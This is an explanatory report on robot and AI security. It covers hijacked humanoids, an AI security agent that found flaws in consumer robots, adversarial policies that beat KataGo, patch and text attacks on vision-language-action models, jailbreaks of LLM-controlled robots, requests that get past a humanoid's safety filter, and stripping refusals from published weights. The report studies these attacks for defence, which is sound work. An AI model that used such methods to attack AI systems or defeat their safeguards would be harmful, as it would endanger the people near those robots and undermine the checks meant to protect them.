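Laflamme used two robots in the same room to test whether one hacked G1 could attack another. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes a similar demonstration at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. A hijacked humanoid passed the attack by short-range radio to a second robot with no network connection and took it over within minutes. The robot then struck a mannequin on the researchers' command.

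These tests are better evidence than the 2025 claim, but two robots are too few to show whether an infection would keep spreading. That depends on R, the average number of further robots that each infected robot reaches before someone stops it. If R is 2, one infected robot leads to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth round alone. If R is 0.5, the outbreak dies out after an average of two robots, counting the original one:

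```
1 + R + R² + R³ + …  =  1 / (1 − R)  =  2
```

A successful test on two robots doesn't establish R, the average number of robots that each compromised robot goes on to compromise. R could be well above 1 in a warehouse with dozens of identical humanoids, but it might be close to zero for robots in separate homes, because Bluetooth has a short range and owners may switch the robots off.

Unitree's server fix probably also reduced the danger. The Bluetooth attack needs a separate key for each robot, and the servers should no longer give a user the key for another user's robot. An organisation with many G1s on one account might still be at risk if an attacker got into that account.

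### An AI agent with a human beside it

The Unitree researchers were specialists, and several of their projects took months. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues argued in *Cybersecurity AI* that such specialists are no longer necessary. They used CAI, an AI agent for security testing, on three consumer robots and reported 38 flaws. The agent started with each product's name but no technical documents.

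| Robot | Flaws | What the researchers did | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Gained root access through a maintenance service that had no password | Other owners' mowers would obey commands sent through the maker's server |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Connected over Bluetooth without a password and retrieved owners' data from the maker's server | An arithmetic error might reverse a motor setting while someone is wearing the device |
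| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Ran 16 commands over Bluetooth without a password, including motor control and a factory reset | An attacker nearby could switch off the suction while the robot is on a window |

The researchers scored 30 of the 38 flaws as critical or high in severity. They identified two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading code and never confirmed them with a working attack. They also saw data from another company's air conditioner while testing the window cleaner's cloud service, but couldn't reproduce this later.

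The three assessments took about seven hours in total, or roughly three if three agents worked at the same time. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, nearly five times as long. They acknowledge that the agent's times are approximate and not controlled measurements. In the abstract, however, they claim that finding these flaws would previously have taken months.

The paper reports only one comparison with an actual human-led assessment. An outside team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and obtained similar results. If the other two robots had taken the same team equally long, the total would have been 15 hours, about twice the agent's time. (If several people worked through those five hours, the agent would have saved more labour than this suggests.)

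A human operator also guided the agent through each assessment and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud servers. The researchers write that they identified the exoskeleton's flaws themselves with the agent's support, but elsewhere they credit the agent with finding all 38 autonomously. Because the researchers are security specialists, the study doesn't test their claim that anyone with such a tool could do the same. The earlier experiment in which novices almost doubled their rate with a language model makes the claim more plausible, but those novices were analysing small test programs.

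These robots were also easy targets. Many of the flaws were missing passwords or secrets left in a phone app, and exploiting those is much easier than undoing the obfuscation that Qu and colleagues faced. The agent's success shows that a maker can't assume nobody will look for flaws, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do against a product with reasonable protection.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed CAI and sells protective software for robots, so they have a commercial interest in the paper's conclusions, including its recommendation of AI-based defences. The flaws are still real, but this interest is a reason to be careful with the time savings, which were loosely measured. Hypershell told the researchers that it wasn't accepting vulnerability reports, which made outside checking harder.

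### Robots in 2017 and 2026

Lucas Apa, a co-author of the study, works for the security company IOActive and had already examined robots there in 2017. He and Cesar Cerrudo found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots for homes, businesses and factories, including network services without passwords, unencrypted communications and unsigned firmware. In IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), Apa writes that the same kinds of flaw turned up in 2026, and that none of the three robots in the new study had the basic protections he and Cerrudo had recommended.

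This is good evidence that companies still sell robots with old, avoidable mistakes, but weak evidence about whether robots in general have become more or less secure, because the two projects examined different products from different makers. The totals average about four flaws per robot in 2017 and almost 13 in 2026, but the difference could reflect better tools, a different way of counting or the choice of robots. Apa's comparison also isn't independent of the 38-flaw study, and IOActive sells security assessments of robots.

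Some details also became more alarming in the retelling. Apa writes that anyone up to 70 metres away can run all 177 of the exoskeleton's Bluetooth commands without a password. In the study, the researchers listed those 177 commands from the app's code, and the 70 metres came from a data sheet for the radio module in the window cleaner.

The comparison leaves out some signs of improvement. Quarta and colleagues found no protection against memory errors on ABB's main computer in 2017, whereas Laflamme had to get around randomised memory addresses on the G1. Some makers also responded to researchers in 2017. IOActive (2017) reported that Rethink Robotics appeared to have patched the major problems in its Baxter and Sawyer robots. Other makers promised fixes but never delivered them.

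None of these projects can show what share of robots an attacker could break into. Researchers choose products they can afford, and attempts that find nothing are less likely to be published or presented at a conference. The projects also share researchers. Mayoral-Vilches worked on both the G1 and the consumer robots, and Laflamme co-authored the 38-flaw study. The findings are best supported where separate groups reached the same result, as when Huang and colleagues found the key that Makris had published.

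The experiments also can't show how often criminals attack robots or how many people those attacks hurt. In his 2025 report, Mayoral-Vilches quoted a survey that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Apa argues that a deliberate attack could kill someone, citing an accident in which a woman died after an industrial robot restarted at a factory in Alabama.

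## Experiments on AI models and learned controllers that attackers can copy

Most of the robot break-ins exploited ordinary programs, such as a Bluetooth service or a chatbot that accepts files. Many machines now also depend on learned models, and an attacker can learn much less from reading a model's weights than from reading a program. But an attacker with a copy of the model can use a computer to search for inputs that make it fail. In the board game Go, this kind of search found ways to beat programs far stronger than any human, and did so again after developers and researchers had tried to harden them. The evidence on robots is thinner and comes mostly from simulation.

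### How a search uses the weights

In most learned models, a small change to an input changes the output slightly. The gradient lists a slope for each input, which gives the direction and size of the resulting change. An attacker who knows the slopes can change every input in the direction that does the most damage.

Suppose a robot stops when its score for "person in the way" is above 0, and calculates the score from three brightness values between 0 and 1. (This model is invented, and far smaller than a real one.)

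```
score = 2a − 3b + 0.5c
```

With a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and c = 0.4, the score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot stops. The slopes are 2, −3 and 0.5, so lowering a, raising b and lowering c each reduce the score. Changing each value by 0.15 in these directions reduces the score by 0.15 × (2 + 3 + 0.5) = 0.825. The score is then −0.025, so the robot keeps driving.

A person would probably notice a change of 0.15. But a camera image has many more values, and tiny changes to all of them add up. With 10,000 values whose slopes average 0.01 in size, changing each value by just over 0.008 is enough to cancel a score of 0.8. Each change is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

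In a real network the slopes change as the input changes, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the slopes and repeats. With white-box access, a single backward pass through the network gives all 10,000 slopes. With black-box access, the simplest method is to change one value at a time and measure the effect on the score, which takes 10,000 extra queries per step. Other methods need fewer queries, but a maker who runs the model on a server can still limit or monitor queries. If the server returns only "stop" or "go", most small changes will have no visible effect.

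Fooling a robot in a room is harder than fooling a model with an altered image file, because the attacker can't set each pixel in the robot's camera. They might put up a printed pattern instead, which would have to work from different distances and in different light.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the promising moves. With 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one position examined, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

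Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. During training, it could run any position through a copy of KataGo's network and get the output, but not read the weights, so it could not use KataGo's gradients. Anyone who can run a copy of a product has at least this much access.

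The adversary started with random weights and learned from its games against the copy. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with more and more search. When it looked ahead, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing no longer affected the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

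The researchers repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the original version at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

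Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $53,000. Even amateurs beat the adversary, which wins against KataGo only because it has learned KataGo's mistakes.

### From the copy to other programs

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

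The adversary program transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept predicting the moves KataGo would make instead of theirs. The human expert, by contrast, had understood the idea and could adapt it. An attacker may therefore be able to discover a weakness from a copy of a similar product, but may need more work to turn it into a reliable attack on the real target. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could learn an attack on an open program and use it on a closed one.

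### Attempts to harden the program

After Wang and colleagues published their first results, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary couldn't win any of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the hardened networks, it won 47% of games against a network using 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

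Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary against KataGo and then training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they built a Go program around a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might make them misjudge large rings.

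| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by a newly trained cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, network of December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

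The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers trained a different adversary for each network, and some adversaries had more training than others, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The higher figure for May 2024 doesn't mean KataGo had become weaker since December.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 network. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more. Training the adversary took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo.

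The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, the hardened program lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. A new adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Within the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing, but the defender also has to find the attacks that others might discover.

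The successful adversaries differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. To a person, these variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo didn't learn a general defense from the examples. In ordinary software, a length check in a pump controller blocks every message that is too long, including ones nobody has tried. Retraining gives no such guarantee for attacks that differ from the examples.

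Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these programs learn. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that exposes some of its mistakes. They suggest training against a more varied group of opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still probing it. Their results don't rule out that a much larger effort could succeed.

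### Go since then

The cyclic weakness seems to have persisted. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, adapted from a podcast interview, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with. In 2026 KataGo moved to transformer networks. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That claim is about ordinary games, and the earlier transformer also played those well but lost 78% of its games against its adversary, so only a newly trained attack would test the new networks.

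In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months and played with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought a human might need six. Shin said KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", since it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind.

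Shin's months of study show another use of a program that anyone can run. But in the deciding game he concentrated on territory and stayed comfortably ahead throughout, whereas the cyclic adversary plays badly until KataGo makes a huge mistake. Shin said he couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

Go programs may not be typical of AI systems, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In some ways a Go program should be easier to defend than a robot, because its opponent can only make legal moves on a small board, while a robot meets people, objects and lighting that its maker can't list in advance. But a robot can slow down or call for help, and an attacker who misjudges its surroundings may not get to try again.

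### Robots that turn pictures and words into movement

Some robots use a language model to break an instruction into steps. Others use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into movements. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security of robots built on such models, separates attacks on the model itself, such as hiding harmful behaviour in its weights, from attacks through the rest of the robot or its cloud services.

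Experiments with full access to a model's weights have produced severe failures. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), Taowen Wang and colleagues used gradients to design a small coloured patch and placed it in the camera's view. The patch cut the robot's success rate to zero on some simulated tasks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones, Robey and colleagues searched for strings of text instead. Adding such text once, at the start of a task, could make commonly used models produce any movement they were capable of.

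But an attacker doesn't always need the weights. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues tried to talk language models into directing harmful actions. They had full access to a self-driving model, partial access to a wheeled Jackal robot and only query access to a Unitree Go2. Their success rates often reached 100%, including on the Go2. The three systems differed, and the method relied on persuasive wording, which needs no gradients, so the results don't measure how much the weights help. They do suggest that keeping a model on a server won't protect it against attacks made through ordinary conversation.

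These results also concern different kinds of failure. A patch that makes a robot arm drop a cup disrupts the task, but the attacker may have little control over what happens next. Directing the arm to hit a particular person is harder, and a fall in the success rate from 100% to 0% does not prove that an attacker can do it.

Another limit of filtering harmful requests is that a harmless request can lead a robot to make a dangerous movement. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should also check each planned action against the physical conditions around it.

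### Defeating a humanoid's safety filter with ordinary requests

Some robots make that check with a safety filter, which sits between the controller and the motors and changes a command only when the robot gets too close to something. In October 2026, Bao, Li and colleagues showed in *Not an Accident* how an attacker could get past such filters by making an acceptable request.

One common type of filter works as follows. It calculates a danger index φ from the distance to an obstacle and how quickly that distance is shrinking. When φ is above zero, the filter solves this problem many times a second:

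```
choose the command u closest to the requested command u_ref
such that φ falls at a rate of at least η
```

The designer sets η, which Bao and colleagues call the escape rate. If η is too low, the robot may react too gently to avoid a collision. If it is too high, the motors may be unable to meet the demand, so the problem has no solution. The right value depends on the robot's posture, its speed and the obstacles around it. The filter plans only one step ahead.

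An arm's speed alone can determine whether a filter stops it in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that the filter reacts when the arm is 5 cm from an obstacle, and that the arm can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice that deceleration. At half a metre per second, the arm needs about 1.6 cm and stops in time. At one metre per second, it needs 6.25 cm and hits the obstacle, even though the filter reacted as designed.

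The attack uses this dependence. A robot has to move its hand from A to B, which it can do safely. The attacker asks it to reach C first, which is safe too. But moving from C to B brings the arm towards an obstacle at a speed or in a posture that the filter can't handle. In a hospital, a visitor might add C by asking for a glass of water while the robot is delivering medicine.

Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the room, the robot's current task, and the filter with its settings. To learn about the filter, the attacker can buy the same robot, extract its software and test requests in a simulator. At the scene, they need only an ordinary user's access, though the study also assumes that they can get their request into the schedule at the right moment.

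The researchers found a successful attack on each of seven filters in a simulated scene with one obstacle. They chose both the obstacle's position and the extra request, which made attacks easier to find. They then picked one attack per filter at random and reproduced the failures on a real Unitree G1. These tests used only the robot's upper body and a stationary obstacle, partly because a collision could ruin the $50,000 robot.

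Changing the setting didn't reliably solve the problem. In one case, raising η prevented the collision, but raising it further made the attack work again. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had switched between the wrist and the elbow, and at some points the motors couldn't move the nearest part away as fast as the filter required.

In a larger simulated test, the search program SIREN had 125 trials per scene, which took about an hour on one Apple computer. After each batch, it focused on the requests that had come closest to causing a failure. It found 3,277 successful requests, compared with 1,760 for random guessing. That is 1.86 times as many, not the three times stated in the abstract. The text also gives the number of scenes as 35, but the results table lists 40, which matches its success rates of 65.5% and 35.2%.

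Even random requests worked about a third of the time, so in these scenes an innocent user could cause the same failure by accident. But the researchers had chosen scenes where they already knew an attack existed, and they say they can't estimate how common such scenes are. They also counted cases where the robot got stuck without hitting anything as failures. The tests left out errors in the robot's perception, which could spoil an attack or make it worse.

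A simple precaution is to refuse new requests in the middle of a planned sequence, though this reduces flexibility somewhat. Bao and colleagues think a full solution would need filters that look further ahead, which remains a research problem.

Robot software may also face an arms race like the one in Go. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents took turns attacking and defending two simulated systems, a self-driving car and a walking G1 robot. In the driving test, new attacks defeated earlier defences, defenders partly recovered, and some failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth of eight rounds, the attackers were targeting the new defences themselves. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers ran each contest only once, with a car on an empty 60-metre road and a robot walking three metres on flat ground.

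### How attackers get the model

White-box attacks need the model's weights, which are stored on any phone or robot that runs the model. Sun and colleagues (*Mind Your Weight(s)*, 2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained learned models. In 41% of these, the model was unprotected, and anyone could copy it from the installation package. They also tried to extract protected models while the apps were running, and succeeded with 66% of those they tested. Encrypting a model has the same weakness as encrypting the G1's configuration files.

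Those apps performed tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well robot makers protect their models. But the same approach can work on a robot. Huang and colleagues copied all the stored software from a Go2 over USB, which would have included any model stored in the same place. Bao and colleagues mention that attackers might also get models from firmware published online or through the ports that engineers use to test circuit boards. Protected hardware can make models harder to extract.

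If the model stays on a server, an attacker can try to imitate it. The invented scoring model above has only three weights. An attacker who sees the exact score could set one brightness value to 1 and the others to 0, and the score would equal the weight for that value. Three such queries would reveal the whole model. To imitate a network with billions of weights, attackers usually collect many of its inputs and outputs and train a new model to give similar answers.

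A copy that imitates the original well on typical inputs may still be a poor guide to the original's weaknesses. If someone trained a copy of KataGo on a million ordinary games, it might choose the same move as KataGo almost every time, but those games would contain few of the rings of stones that the cyclic attack depends on. The copy could therefore have the same weakness, a milder one or a different one. An attacker would have to try the attack on KataGo itself to find out.

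*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), a study of a digital card game, gives some support to this concern. Closer imitations didn't necessarily play better, and programs that were evenly matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The researchers trained only one such opponent for each program, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, programs that perform almost equally well in normal play can differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit.

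But models can share a weakness even when neither was copied from the other. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer only on its own games, yet the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it without any extra training. An attacker who can't obtain or imitate a robot's model might therefore learn something from another model with similar training. Many robots may also be built on the same published model, so a weakness in it could affect products from several makers.

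### When the maker publishes the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that others can run, study and adapt it. An attacker then doesn't have to extract or imitate the model, and the developer can't take the copies back. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only changes the weights. Someone who has the weights can change them again to remove the refusals, typically with far less effort than it took to build the model. Filters that the developer runs on its own server don't apply to a copy on someone else's computer.

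The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, instead of relying on the model to refuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

The new model therefore still gained 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained. This is probably because much of hacking consists of general skills, such as reading code, finding mistakes and testing ideas, which a useful programming model also needs. Removing data should work better for specialised knowledge with few harmless uses.

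Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, because the attacker has to supply the material. The attacker can train the published model on it or, more simply, give the model the relevant documents while it works. Much of what Moonshot removed is presumably still available elsewhere, so leaving it out makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

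## How many deployed machines are exposed

A flaw found in one machine threatens the others only if an attacker can reach them. In 2023, internet-wide scans found about 57 cleaning robots at a time that anyone could connect to. In 2026, someone who had taken apart a single Shark vacuum cleaner could watch 1.5 million others through the maker's servers. The figures differ so much partly because a home router normally blocks outside connections, while the robot behind it keeps a connection open to its maker. Neither figure counts robots that anyone took over.

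### The Jeep recall

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from a house miles away while a journalist from *Wired* drove it along a highway. They reached its entertainment system over the mobile network, through a service that required no password. They replaced the firmware on a chip linking that system to the rest of the car, which let them cut the transmission and, at low speed, disable the brakes.

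Miller and Valasek estimated how many other vehicles they could reach by searching the mobile network for the same service and using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. As an example with invented figures, suppose one scan finds 1,000 cars and a later scan also finds 1,000, two of which were in the first. The first scan then seems to have found two in every thousand cars, so there are about 500,000 in total. Their actual estimate was up to 471,000 vehicles.

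Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A recall covers vehicles sold with the faulty part, whether or not an attacker can reach them, so the larger number doesn't show that the estimate of reachable vehicles was wrong. The mobile operator, Sprint, also blocked the connection inside its network, which protected owners who never installed the update.

### When a genuine login opens other people's machines

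In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal found that the login token for his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner also worked for nearly 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). The vacuums send messages to a DJI server, which passes them on to subscribers, and Azdoufal could subscribe to everyone's messages. Within nine minutes his program had listed 6,700 devices and collected over 100,000 messages. With only the serial number of a journalist's vacuum, he could see what it was doing and the layout of the home. TechSpot puts the total at over 10,000 DJI devices, which may include products other than vacuums.

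The server checked that the caller was genuine, but not which machines the caller had a right to use. In outline, the difference is this:

```
weak:    accept the request if the caller's token is genuine

strict:  accept the request if the caller's token is genuine
         and the caller has permission for that particular machine
```

Security specialists call the first check authentication and the second authorisation. Shark's vacuums had the same weakness. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the digital certificate that one vacuum used to identify itself to the maker's cloud service. The service accepted commands for other vacuums from anyone holding that certificate. In Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls this a common design mistake.

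The Shark case also shows a limit of giving every unit its own key. Shark had issued each vacuum its own certificate, so there was no shared secret to steal, but a single certificate gave access to other vacuums because the server didn't tie it to one machine.

Andreas Makris, who had earlier published Unitree's shared Bluetooth key, found that every Yarbo robot lawnmower had the same root password. If an owner changed it, the next update restored the original, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. Makris also got into Yarbo's servers, where TechSpot reports that he could see information from around 11,000 devices, about 5,000 of them in the United States. He needed only a mower's serial number to steer it and watch through its cameras.

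TechRadar describes a test for The Verge in which Makris remotely drove a 90 kg mower outside a family home in upstate New York from Germany. The test is much stronger evidence of physical danger than a list of serial numbers, though it involved one mower, not 11,000. Makris started with the company's Android app in March, according to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), and published his findings on 7 May.

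Yarbo first told him that the remote access was deliberate and helped it support customers. It later repaired some flaws in the app, but the most serious flaws were still in the mowers' firmware when SlashGear wrote about the case. GCVE (2026), a public record of the flaw, lists firmware up to version 2.3.9 as affected.

SharkNinja, Shark's parent company, could protect its customers much faster once it acted. Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March and published it on 13 July. The company fixed it on 20 July by changing permissions on its servers, so owners had nothing to install. A flaw in a central server can expose a whole fleet, but the maker can also fix it for every machine at once. A password stored in firmware stays on each mower until that mower receives an update.

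### Seen, reachable and taken over

Tokay0 monitored one of the regions into which Amazon, which hosts Shark's cloud service, divides its data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* gives the results:

| What tokay0 observed in Shark vacuums | Number | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers seen in 24 hours | 1,517,605 | These devices exchanged messages with the server |
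| Devices that replied to a test for the command feature | 673,816 (44%) | These could probably have received and run a command |
| Vacuums taken over with another vacuum's certificate | Only tokay0's own | The attack works, including on a different model |

The middle figure is the best estimate of how many vacuums an attacker could have controlled from that region, but a reply shows only that a device appears to have the feature. Measuring how often a command worked would have required running it on a random sample of customers' vacuums, which would have been illegal in many countries.

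CyberInsider (2026) reports that tokay0 thought the true number was higher. That seems likely, because the count leaves out vacuums that were switched off all day. It also leaves out every other region that Shark uses, since a certificate from one region doesn't work in another. But tokay0 also found an older Shark vacuum with stricter permissions. An attacker couldn't have used its certificate against other machines, though it may still have accepted commands sent with another vacuum's certificate. In Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), tokay0 concedes that the exact number is hard to estimate.

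There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw, though they would have had a reason to, because reaching one more vacuum through the server costs almost nothing. In the earlier cost model, a $200,000 search would have paid for itself if each of the 673,816 vacuums were worth 30 cents to the attacker.

### Counting industrial controllers

Internet scans count machines that accept connections from outside. A scanner sends a short request to each of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system, and records the replies.

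On 7 April 2026, the scanning company Censys found 5,219 addresses that replied in EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol, and identified themselves as products of Rockwell Automation or its Allen-Bradley brand. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) responded to a US government warning, issued the same day, that attackers were exploiting such PLCs. Three quarters of the addresses were in the United States. Nearly half of the total were on Verizon's mobile network, which suggests that they belong to pumping stations and other remote sites that connect through a modem. Many devices disclosed their model and firmware version without a login, so an attacker could pick out the outdated ones.

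But the number of replies, 5,219, may not equal the number of controllers. On 30 July, Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) counted 2,945 Rockwell addresses in the United States, down from 3,891 in April. The security company Flare, using a different search service, found 1,610 in the same period. Writing for Flare, which sells monitoring of exposed equipment, Cheek (2026) tried to explain the gap in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*.

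Some sites appear several times. Cheek grouped close neighbours among 434 of the American addresses, which left 285 groups. In one group, 19 addresses on AT&T's network offered exactly the same services, as several devices at one site probably would. If the same ratio holds for all 2,945 addresses, they represent about 1,900 sites.

The scanner also often reaches a modem instead of the controller. In Censys's data, 1,503 of 4,131 addresses (36%) showed the software of one of two common brands of mobile modem. These modems pass the request on to a controller behind them. An owner who secures only the controller may leave the modem open. Some other addresses are decoys. Cheek found 42 on rented cloud servers that all reported the same made-up serial number.

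Other errors make the counts too low. Some old Allen-Bradley controllers don't use EtherNet/IP, and a separate search for them found 41 in the United States, 34 of which were missing from the main data. Controllers on poor mobile links also come and go, so a single check of a waterworks may find nothing because the link is down. Flare found 1,512 controllers at one point in time, after removing decoys, but 2,810 over a month. Few had changed address, so the higher total wasn't just due to double counting.

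For the same reason, the drop of almost a quarter between April and July may not mean that owners disconnected their controllers after the warning. Cheek estimates that 1,600 to 2,100 American sites with Rockwell equipment are reachable at any moment, but has only moderate confidence in this because the 434 addresses weren't a random sample.

The wording of a search can matter even more. Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* describes two searches for British devices that use Modbus, another industrial protocol. A search for anything that replied in Modbus returned 427 results, while a search for devices that gave a product name returned four. Giving that name is optional in Modbus, so a device can work normally without doing it.

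Rockwell's products are a small part of the total. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys counted about 134,000 addresses with industrial control services in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. The errors that Cheek found probably affect this count too, but if they were about the same in both years, owners are connecting equipment at least as fast as others are removing it. Roughly 70% of the addresses are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records list the network operator, not the equipment's owner, so it is hard to find the owners and warn them.

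None of these scans tests whether a controller would accept commands from a stranger. Some of the controllers may require a password, and some may control nothing important. The scans also can't show what share of all controllers is exposed, because they don't detect the ones behind a firewall.

### Robots on the open internet

Scans for robots mostly look for the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that carries messages between a robot's parts. In its first version, a central program tracks those parts and, by default, accepts connections and commands from anyone.

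DeMarinis and colleagues, in *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018), searched the whole IPv4 internet for systems running ROS. With permission from a research group at an American university, they read images from the sensors on the group's robot and made it move. Brown University (2018), where the team worked, said they had found up to 100 exposed systems, up to 19 of which seemed to be fully working robots.

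Three more scans followed in autumn 2023. Chen, Der and colleagues, in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles* (2024), found an average of 194 systems per scan, compared with 123 in the earlier scans by their count.

| Type of system | Average per scan, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cleaning robots | 57 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 10 |
| Drones | 8 |
| Tutorial programs | 7 |
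| Unclassified | 82 |
| Simulations | 31 |

The researchers identified simulations from signs such as a known simulator's name or the use of simulated time, and classed everything else as probably physical. This may overcount physical systems, since half of the systems in that group had no clear sign of what they were. Cleaning robots, which were absent from the earlier results, account for most of the increase. The share of systems at research institutions fell from about 70% to 35%, so exposure had spread from laboratories to homes and businesses.

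The set of exposed systems also changed between scans. Of the 381 different addresses found across the three scans, 61 appeared in all three, 80 in two and 240 in only one. The total is almost twice the average for a single scan, although a robot whose address changed would be counted more than once.

Chen and colleagues also put decoy ROS systems online to see who would connect. They found people scanning for ROS but no sign that any of them meant harm. This is mildly reassuring, but the decoys ran only a tutorial program, and the study is about three years old. The researchers' own scans covered only the first version of ROS on its usual port, so they give little evidence about robots that use the second version or a maker's own system.

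Robots that a scan can't find may still be easy to reach from inside a building. In 2026, a researcher at the security company Claroty found that anyone who could connect to a certain service on Universal Robots' factory arms could run commands on them without a password. Universal Robots says its robots aren't meant to be reachable from the internet and that company firewalls normally prevent it. But an infected computer on the same factory network could reach them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*. Universal Robots has released a fix.

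### What databases of robot flaws count

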